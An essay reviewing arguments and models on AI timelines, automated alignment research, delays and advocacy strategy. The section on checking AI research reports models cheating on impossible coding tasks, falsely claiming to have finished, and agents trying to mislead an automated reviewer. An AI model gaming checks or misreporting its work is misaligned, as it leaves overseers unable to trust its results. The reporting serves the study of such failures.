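Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that an incomplete research agenda can still guide the research of future AIs. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about which problems matter. On this view, even if AI is certain to arrive soon, it is worth making progress on theory that humans would need decades to make useful, such as the agent foundations work that MIRI once concentrated on.

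A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Working on theory also takes time away from current systems and governance. Today's research agendas may be wrong, and could then mislead the AIs that inherit them. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe that their work will matter despite short timelines.

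Suppose the donor's five-year project keeps a tenth of its value if AI arrives before it is finished. Its expected value then rises from 25% to 32.5% of its full value. The three-year law, at 41.7%, is still the better choice if both would reduce the risk equally. But the research becomes the better choice if unfinished work keeps more than about 22% of its value. This comparison slightly undervalues advocacy, since an unfinished campaign can also leave something useful, such as a drafted bill.

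Someone also has to direct the AIs to work on the agenda. One commenter under *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* thought this would depend on the leaders of AI companies, and that researchers should therefore make their agendas credible to those leaders. Another replied that outsiders can use publicly available models, because several companies are close to the frontier and only one of them has to sell access.

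Others doubted that outsiders would keep getting access to the best models. Companies might keep those models to themselves, or use most of their computing power for their own research. If progress accelerates, a model 90 days out of date could be as far behind the newest one as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that outsiders can't count on getting a company's newest model, even one it had planned to release.

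### Research that can wait

If AI will soon do some research much faster, it may be better to wait. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* gives a simple condition for this:

T + d < A

Starting a research project today gains nothing if researchers could wait for a better tool and still finish before anyone will use the results. The post's example is a study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. Nobody can use such a study until spacecraft can reach those resources.

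Suppose an engineering-heavy safety project would take a researcher a year today, but agents available in 18 months could do it in three months. If a company will need the result in 24 months, she should wait and spend the year on something else, but if it will need the result in 20 months, waiting would make the project a month late. She doesn't know these dates exactly, so she should leave a wide margin when being late would be disastrous.

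Engineering is the most obvious work to postpone. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, all participants expected engineering tasks to be the main driver of automation over the next five years. Progress in 2026 has been faster than some specialists expected, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes several successive models that exceeded the author's expectations on easily checked software tasks. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* therefore suggests that researchers write detailed plans and postpone some heavier projects until agents can do them.

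Some work can't be postponed. A demonstration meant to influence a vote is useless after the vote, and a security flaw in a deployed system needs fixing now. Some data also takes years to collect, however clever the analyst. A commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post gave the example of research on ageing, where long-running studies started today will give future AIs more data to work with.

### Fixing known faults

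The argument for handing research over to AI depends on what AI can do as a researcher. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

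For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model. They read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance the method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. Because this was a geometric mean, a method scored zero if performance on even one benchmark didn't improve. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

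For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

In the study, 28 paid safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, also spent up to eight hours each developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

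Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The experiment does show that agents can cheaply produce many promising methods for people to refine.

The work by Chen and colleagues also bears on Vladimir_Nesov's argument. They started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So AIs may not need human agendas where a benchmark measures their progress. Removing the literature review in a test on sycophancy cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, which suggests that the agents benefited from earlier human research, but this is weak evidence because the test was a single run. Agent foundations, Vladimir_Nesov's main example, has no comparable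 benchmarks, so AIs may need more guidance there.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 did a useful part of the work of aligning a slightly more capable model, Opus 4.8. Sonnet trained an early version of Opus 4.8, which after about 60 hours scored 65% on an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released, which had full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

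### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from the data a model was given. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget to produce a paper on each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

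Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for practical problems, such as a bug in the agent software.

The two agents' judgment was much worse. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

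Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own answers. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

The main experiments in both studies used the same model, so much of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. An agent that can measure its progress can recover from a bad idea by trying a hundred others. Without such a measure, it has to judge which ideas are worth testing properly and when to start over.

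AIs that fail at whole projects may still be able to help with research. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that people and AIs can speed up research together by each doing the parts they are good at. METR's November estimate that development at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as in previous years fits this view. That estimate is more recent than either experiment, but it covers AI development as a whole, so safety research may have sped up by more or less.

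### Which research speeds up first

The same AI that helps with safety research can also help companies build more powerful AI. Handing safety research over to AI works only if AI can do it reliably before becoming dangerous. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes the hopeful case, in which people use AI to multiply alignment work before AI has both the ability and the motivation to take over.

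*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares two scenarios. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, but alignment research doesn't speed up much until 2032, when it is already far behind. In the other, alignment research speeds up first, and researchers solve major problems before they become urgent.

To guess which is more likely, the post rates five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. Higher scores mean AI should speed up the work more easily. These are the averages for each group.

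| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear feedback on progress | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger from a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
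| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research scores higher than safety research in the forecast, mainly because it is easier to see whether it is succeeding. But the author spent only about a week on the forecast and is unsure of the weights. The two would score equally if the weight on computing power were about 5.5 instead of 2.5. Someone who thinks a shortage of chips will severely limit capabilities research could therefore reach the opposite conclusion.

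A commenter under *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* thought that capabilities research would slow down once AIs can do week-long tasks well, because developers will need even longer tasks to test whether a new model is better. Many safety experiments might still need only minutes or hours. But Chen and colleagues expect work on harder safety problems to slow down too, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

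Alignment theory had the lowest score of all ten areas, at 4.04. This is a problem for Vladimir_Nesov's argument, because the research that people are least likely to finish in time may also be the last that AI can take over. David Africa, who graded one of the papers in the Kirgis study, has tentatively estimated that AI will automate well-defined theoretical work just 6 to 12 months after it automates experimental machine learning. Less well-defined theory would presumably take longer. If AI becomes dangerous soon after it automates experimental work, even six months could be too long.

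### Checking what the AIs produce

People also need to know whether the AIs' results are right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research are scheming.

One concern is about questions that have no clear test and that people tend to judge badly, such as how much an honesty test reveals about a far more capable AI. If people train AIs to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. AIs may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Later work exposes such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment, people might discover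 them only after deploying a dangerous AI.

Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

A large number of reassuring papers can be misleading too. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. The chance falls to about 0.1% if the papers are independent, but only to 33% if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption and so amount to one piece of evidence. AI systems that do research are especially likely to share assumptions if they share training methods and data.

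The agents in Anthropic's study worked on problems that were much easier to check, but they still cheated occasionally. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

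*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes checking a piece of research from checking the process that produced it. People who can't follow an argument might still trust it if they have good evidence about the AI that wrote it. But that evidence also comes from alignment research, so it is hard to start without some results that humans can check themselves.

Human checking also limits how much time AI can save. If it takes up a quarter of a project's time, and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole project goes only about three times faster. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only four times faster.

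### What this means for the choice

Automation already reduces the value of some human research. AI agents can tune training methods against public benchmarks for a few dollars an hour. A researcher who would spend the year on that work could instead build tests for failures that don't yet have any, since the agents need something to measure. She could also study how to check AI research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with an AI's help.

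Similar reasoning applies to policy research. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* predicts that if progress after AGI is slower, institutions will have more help from AI in understanding problems and devising solutions. A routine white paper that nobody will need for two years can probably wait. Lobbying is harder to postpone, because officials have to know and trust an advocate before a crisis comes.

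Automation could also make a well-timed delay much more valuable. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Greenblatt, who calls it quite optimistic. The estimate assumes that AI makes research three times faster for one year and ten times faster for another. Even if practical difficulties halved the benefit, safety researchers would gain about six extra years of progress.

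On those figures, safety research would advance about five years in the second year. A six-month delay then would allow about two and a half years' worth of research at today's pace, while the same delay now would allow little more than six months' worth. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists among possible views the similar idea of getting as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stopping to do safety work. A company that tried this might stop too late.

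Extra months would still be useful even with more AI labour. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that doubling research resources may not double the speed of progress, because two teams may repeat each other's work. If the speed of research were proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, doubling their number would produce 41% more progress over the same period, while doubling the time would produce 100% more.

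The kind of delay matters too. To gain those two and a half years, a policy would have to stop companies from using AI to build more powerful AI while letting safety researchers keep using it. MIRI, which doubts that alignment research will succeed in time, wants a much earlier halt. Its proposed limit on training would prevent companies from building the more capable AIs that this plan relies on to do research. Two advocates who both say they want to buy time could therefore oppose each other's bills.

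If a law takes two years to produce, work on it has to start long before the extra months of research time it is meant to provide. Advocates could campaign now for a rule that takes effect only once companies have automated much of their research. Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act has a similar trigger. It would require audits when companies use AI to build better AI, although an audit isn't a pause. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests smaller measures, such as using each new model only for safety research for its first month, or reserving a share of computing power for that research. A company could do either without a law, but that would give its rivals an advantage.

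## What advocacy can cost

When a safety research project fails, people usually lose little more than the money and time they put into it. A failed advocacy campaign can also make the next one harder, and a successful campaign to slow AI delays the technology's benefits for everyone.

Research can also do harm. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) argues that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger risks than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a reckless company might hold back a system at 30% risk but launch it if a safety technique cut the risk to 10%.

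### How long people alive today should wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out how much delay is in the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, where the patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon but may also die while waiting.

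His basic model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, with a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Each year of delay removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. The goal is to maximise the present population's expected years of life, without counting future generations.

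If delay doesn't reduce the risk at all, launching immediately is better than never launching whenever the risk is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about as much as 40 years for certain. If delay does reduce the risk, another year of waiting is worthwhile when it prevents more expected deaths from AI than it allows from other causes. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay lowers it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and a launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, which is also a loss of 2 points. So 20% is close to the level at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The exact level is:

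(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which delay reduces the risk (0.105 for a 10% reduction each year). The waiting times below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column comes from the formula.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | p(doom) 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% | Launch once risk falls to |
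| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch | 97% |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

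A higher p(doom) justifies a longer delay, but only if people use the delay to make AI safer. Even someone whose p(doom) is 80% shouldn't accept a delay that achieves nothing. If safety work halves the risk every year, someone at 99% should want a delay only a year longer than someone at 50% should.

The model probably overestimates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of the world's population dies each year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is about 0.8%. If we use 1%, to allow for today's population growing older, and assume that risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait for someone who puts the risk at 20% rises from eight months to nearly nine years. Someone who puts it at 5% should still launch immediately.

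The answer also depends on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. If it raised their remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, they should accept a risk of at most 33% when choosing between launching now and never launching. At Bostrom's original death rate, the wait for someone who puts the risk at 20% would then be about 11 years.

### What economic growth can justify

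Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. He assumes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the largest acceptable risk is about 35%. If each doubling adds less value than the last, as is more commonly assumed, it is 4.9%.

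On that assumption, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because consumption can improve a person's life only so much. If AI also halved the death rate, the justifiable risk would rise to about 30%. The strongest objection to delaying AI is therefore that people will die waiting for cures, not that they will be poorer.

A delay also sacrifices more than safety spending does. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He also assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP each year on reducing the risk, even if it cares only about people alive today. If the risk is 0.5%, it should still spend 8.3%. Spending isn't worthwhile in some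 of his scenarios, mainly when the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it.

At a p(doom) of 1%, delay is not worthwhile in Bostrom's model unless safety work removes nearly all the risk within a year, while in Jones's model it is worth spending a large share of the economy on safety. Someone with a low p(doom) can therefore support much more research and still oppose a pause. They could also support advocacy for public funding of safety work, but not for slowing AI.

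### Counting future generations

People who care about future generations usually have more reason to delay AI, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would leave most future people only slightly worse off. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should keep waiting as long as delay reduces the extinction risk from AI by more than it increases the risk from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. Binder uses a similar rule.

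If those other risks add up to 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the AI risk each year, she should wait until the AI risk falls to about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. If the other risks are 1% a year, she should wait only about eight years.

The option to wait makes a big difference here. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, society must either use AI now or never use it, and putting more weight on the future can then make a huge risk acceptable. These are the limits if AI brings infinite consumption:

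| | AI doesn't change death rates | AI halves death rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary weight on the future | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Much more weight on the future | 3.1% | 91.2% |

The 91.2% figure arises because giving up AI would also deny longer lives to every later generation. But if society could launch AI safely in 20 years, most of those generations would still benefit. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk.

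Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An advocate's own reason for supporting a long pause may be the interests of future people, but they will need other arguments for voters who hope for a cure in their own lifetimes.

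### When a delay makes AI safer

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers build AGI and before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, safety work removes risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year, then slows again. In this scenario, someone who puts the initial risk at 50% should want a pause of 1.3 years after AGI is built.

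In the same scenario, that person would ideally have developers reach AGI immediately and then pause, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years. This is almost the opposite of MIRI's proposal to stop well before anyone builds such a system. But the speeds are Bostrom's guesses, and MIRI would deny that it is safe to build AGI and then study it. If researchers couldn't control the system during the pause, the period of fast safety work would not happen.

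Short pauses don't always pass a cost-benefit test either. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to a six-month pause before using AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk. The pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. It was beneficial only if extra consumption kept much of its value as people got richer, and if either the pause lowered the risk to 0.9% or society put more weight on the future. The largest gain was 3.27% of the future's value, while losses were around 0.4%. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally.

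A delay could even increase the risk. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen, including work moving to less scrupulous developers or into military projects, and rapid progress on chips and algorithms during the pause. He doesn't estimate how likely any of them are. If a pause did make AI more dangerous, people would die because of the delay and humanity would be less likely to survive afterwards, so no p(doom) could justify the pause.

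### Protest and backlash

Much of the evidence on public campaigns comes from other movements. In *Do Protests Work?* (2025), Dickens reviewed the best studies of protest outcomes he could find. He is 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts, but is unsure how far the results generalise. He left out laboratory experiments because what people say in a lab may not match how they behave elsewhere.

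Climate Advocacy Lab's *Protest movements how effective are they* summarises research by Social Change Lab, which found that protests can change the opinions of about 2–5% of the population. There is less evidence that they change policy, and most protest movements achieve little. The research suggests that a few succeed enough to justify funding a range of groups, but a donor choosing one AI group can't assume it will be one of the few that succeed.

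A confrontational group may help more moderate ones. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites Ostarek and colleagues' study of Just Stop Oil, which blocked roads and disrupted events in Britain. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7% after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. If AI advocacy works the same way, a campaign to ban superintelligence could make audit laws look reasonable.

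The Climate Emergency Fund supports climate activism, so it has an interest in such findings. Comparing polls from before and after protests can also mislead. A critic commenting under *Protest movements how effective are they* said the British polls in the Social Change Lab research might reflect only bias, such as people giving the answers they think the pollster wants. More support for an environmental group also doesn't necessarily lead to a new law.

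Protests can backfire. Psyche's *Most protests fail. What are activists doing right when they win?* cites evidence that violent protests in 1968 increased support for law-and-order Republicans and tipped the US presidential election to Richard Nixon. Nonviolent civil rights protests of the same era didn't have this effect. A lawful demonstration outside an AI company is therefore much less likely to do harm than an attack on one, but a movement's leaders can't fully control what its most frightened supporters do.

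A major danger for AI advocacy is that one party adopts the cause and the other rejects it. Fiefia's easy primary win in Utah and the bipartisan House caucus suggest that the parties are still far from that split.

A campaign makes a law less likely if it excites Democrats but loses the four Republican senators they need to pass most bills. Campaigners could first test their messages on randomly chosen Republicans and Democrats, but people's answers in an experiment are weak evidence of how a senator would vote after months of lobbying.

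### Dates that pass without a disaster

Advocates also risk their credibility when they tell the public that advanced AI will arrive soon. A forecaster whose probabilities are right can still look foolish if the event doesn't happen. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, so he thinks it probably won't arrive by then, but a headline may leave readers expecting it.

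The more confidently advocates predict that AI will arrive by a certain date, the more trust they should lose if it doesn't. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that an advocate is a reliable forecaster, and if he isn't, she would give AI only a 5% chance of arriving by 2028. If he told her the chance was 50% and the date passes without AI, her confidence in him should fall to 34%. If he told her it was 90%, her confidence should fall to about 10%.

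People don't always update this way. The senator may remember only that somebody predicted a disaster that didn't happen. Bostrom worries that this would make later warnings harder to take seriously. The risk is greatest for advocates who are unsure when AI will arrive, because it may well come later, when they will still need the senator's trust. Explaining AI's dangers without giving dates, as Elmore does, reduces this risk but gives officials less reason to hurry.

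### Weak rules and stronger ones

A weak law might satisfy the public and make a stronger one less likely. In most of Dickens's historical cases, stronger laws followed weak ones, but the cases don't show that the weak laws caused the stronger ones. A growing problem or a persistent campaign might have produced both, so we would also need to know how often strong laws passed where no weak law existed.

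The recent AI laws are mixed too, since Illinois went further than California while Colorado retreated. Advocates tried asking for a strong law first in California, with SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it, so Colorado's retreat doesn't show that this approach would have worked better.

Suppose a weak law would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, and a strong law would lower it by 5 points in total, whether or not the weak law passed first. Without the weak law, the strong one has a 30% chance of passing in time. The weak law is then worth supporting unless it lowers that chance from 30% to below 12.5%.

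A weak federal law that overrides state laws could do that much damage. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI for three years. On the shorter timelines of the donor in the earlier examples, AI has a 58% chance of arriving within those three years, so the block would probably last until it was too late to change the rules. Someone expecting AI in 2045 could treat the block as a temporary setback. Short timelines also make a weak law less valuable as a first step, because there may not be time to pass a stronger one.

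### Slowing the wrong companies

A voluntary pause slows only the companies willing to join it. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its pause pledge, and a law can have the same problem if some developers ignore it or work in other countries. Suppose two companies are racing to build the first superintelligence. The careful company has a 60% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The reckless one has a 40% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk of catastrophe is 22%.

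If a rule slows only the careful company, so that its chance of winning falls to 30%, the overall risk rises to 31%. The rule would have to cut the risk from each company by about 29% to offset that increase. Advocates therefore have good reason to prefer rules that cover every leading developer, or precautions that take little time. Anthropic's argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, and outsiders can't easily check whether its rivals really are more reckless.

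### Attention that encourages building

Warnings that AI will soon be extremely powerful can also attract people who want that power. Bostrom suggests that a push for a pause could intensify competition between countries by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance. Some people who fear AI, including Anthropic's leaders, build it anyway.

The people who contacted Ben West about short timelines mostly came to care about the risk, but a government starting a secret project wouldn't have contacted him. Drawing attention to what AI can do is probably less harmful now than it was ten years ago, because AI companies already advertise their models' abilities to investors and governments.

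### Which costs a high p(doom) can justify

A high p(doom) makes the cost of waiting easier to accept. Suppose a year's delay would lower the log-odds of doom by a small amount d, and m is the share of people who would die during that year. The delay lowers the risk by about p × (1 − p) × d. Its cost in lives is m × (1 − p), since AI would have saved those people only if it went well. The factor (1 − p) cancels, so if we count only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile when:

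p × d > m

If 1% of people die each year, someone who puts existential risk at 5% should support the delay only if it lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by more than 0.2. The threshold is 0.02 for someone at 50% and about 0.01 for someone at 99%. The chance that a campaign succeeds doesn't change these thresholds, because it multiplies the delay's benefits and harms equally, but it does affect whether the campaign is a good use of money.

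The same isn't true of campaigns that might make AI more dangerous. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of lowering the log-odds of doom by 0.2 and a 70% chance of provoking a backlash that raises them by 0.1. On average it raises them by 0.01, which slightly increases the risk whether it started at 5% or 95%. A pessimist may still accept a large gamble like the one in the earlier example, but only if the possible gains outweigh the possible backlash.

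People who expect a catastrophe can reasonably ask voters to accept slower economic growth and later medical cures in exchange for a delay in AI development that researchers will use well. But expecting a catastrophe is no reason to support a rule that lets the most reckless company win, or a campaign that loses the votes needed to pass a better rule.

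## Why individuals and the movement can choose differently

Most of the examples so far are about a single donor. A student choosing a career, or a movement allocating thousands of people, may need a different answer even with the same timelines and p(doom).

### A two-year degree

In Multiplier, Trevor Levin works out whether someone who wants a policy career should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. He assumes the degree would make her 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036 and make no difference after that.

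If she expects transformative AI at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years before then without the degree, or five with it. Five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness are worth seven ordinary years, so the two options are tied. When Levin replaces the single date with a spread of dates, the degree is barely the better choice.

He then asks when people will make the most important decisions, since many may come after AI can automate AI research. He uses Greenblatt's estimates that 15% of "decision importance" falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. She gives up the first 15 points by studying but gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so studying comes out three points ahead.

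Finally, Levin accounts for leverage. Like Greenblatt, he thinks work aimed at the near future may do more good because it is more neglected and easier to plan, so he gives the years before 2029 triple weight. The degree now loses her 45 points and still gains her only 18, so she should take a job instead.

Any weight above 1.2 (18 divided by 15) would reverse the choice. Levin says his own weights are quite possibly "totally wrong", because he adapted them from a 2024 survey inside the grantmaker Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. But his conclusion would hold even with a weight below three, as long as near-term work is somewhat more valuable than later work.

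The choice is just as sensitive to the 15%. If she raised that figure above 18% and left the next 45 points unchanged, the degree would be the worse choice even without any extra weight. Anyone who followed Lifland in moving a major milestone forward by about three years this November would probably change the 15% by at least three percentage points.

The length of the training also matters. The table extends Levin's method to other courses starting in January 2027 and shows how much each would have to increase her later effectiveness to be worth taking. It assumes that she does nothing else useful while studying.

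| Time spent training | If all years count equally | If the years before 2029 count three times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 3% | 7% |
| One year | 14% | 33% |
| Two years | 33% | 100% |
| Five years | 129% | 243% |

A one-year course that raised her effectiveness by 40% would be worth taking even under Levin's weights. The five-year row understates the value of a doctorate, a common route into technical research, because doctoral students do research while they study and the benefits wouldn't stop in 2036. Still, a student who expects the next two years to matter most should look for the shortest training that gets her a useful job.

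Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that people without a background in AI can move into communications or policy roles in just a couple of months.

Levin doesn't think everyone should avoid degrees, although he is on leave from his own and probably won't return. A master's is at least useful if AI arrives late. He is more doubtful about research aimed at longer timelines, because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

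### How many people should move

Levin's calculation is meant for one person deciding what to do, given what everyone else is doing. If thousands of people followed the same advice, they would change the situation it was based on.

Suppose a movement has 100 equally capable people, with 25 in advocacy and 75 in research. Advocacy and research are equally important, and both have logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the number of people adds the same benefit. With A advocates and R researchers, the total benefit is:

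ln A + ln R

One more advocate adds about 1/25, and one more researcher adds about 1/75. The next person therefore does three times as much good in advocacy as in research. But the best split is 50:50, so only 25 of the researchers should move to advocacy.

| Researchers who move | Advocates : researchers | Good done by the next advocate, compared with the next researcher | Share of the possible gain |
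| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25:75 | 3 times | 0% |
| 10 | 35:65 | 1.9 times | 67% |
| 25 | 50:50 | Equal | 100% |
| 50 | 75:25 | One third | 0% |
| 60 | 85:15 | 0.18 times | −134% |

The first ten people to move from research to advocacy achieve two thirds of the possible gain. If 50 move, the movement is no better off than when it started, and it has also gone through the disruption of 50 career changes. In the model, having no researchers is infinitely bad. That overstates the harm, but the movement would still suffer because advocates would eventually run out of evidence and proposals.

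An even split is best only if advocacy and research are equally important. If research were three times as important, the current split of 25% advocacy and 75% research would already be best, and nobody should switch.

The same reasoning applies to timelines. With Levin's leverage weights applied, the years before 2029 have 44% of the total importance, 2029–2032 has 24%, 2033–2036 has 19%, and later years have 13%. If work aimed at each period also has logarithmic returns, the movement should divide its effort in those proportions. More than half should then go to work aimed at the years after 2028, even though, by the same weights, the student shouldn't spend two years preparing for it. This division is only a rough guide because the weights already account for how crowded each period will be. Levin isn't sure that the field's current division of effort is far from this one.

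In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord similarly recommends that the safety community and governments make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but he doesn't think each person has to hedge against all of them. That seems right for most people, since someone who divides her week between lobbying and alignment theory may do neither well.

Filling gaps in the movement's portfolio is hard without knowing what is in it. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk give early AI too much weight, but he admits that he can't see the full range of their work. A commenter on his essay disagreed, saying that too many people were trying to solve alignment and too few were trying to delay AI. The commenter had also seen almost no research on other AI problems that asked how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Even if the two agreed on the best division of effort,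 they could give a newcomer opposite advice because they disagree about what people are already doing.

Delaney suggests measuring how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. A reader of his post proposed a table rating each kind of work as high, medium or low in leverage for each timeline. This could show where the community is doing too little. Even a crude table would help people who currently have to guess.

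### Different people, same probabilities

Delaney thinks that people who agree on AI timelines should still specialise in different scenarios. Those who already work at leading AI companies or in key government roles should focus on very short timelines, while high school students should focus on longer ones.

On the donor's shorter timelines, five years of preparation have a 25% chance of being finished before AI arrives, so preparing is worthwhile only if it would make a person more than four times as effective. A student who could do 1 unit of good now and 10 units after five years should prepare, because a 25% chance of 10 units is worth 2.5. An official who could do 10 units now and 15 later should act now, because a 25% chance of 15 units is worth only 3.75.

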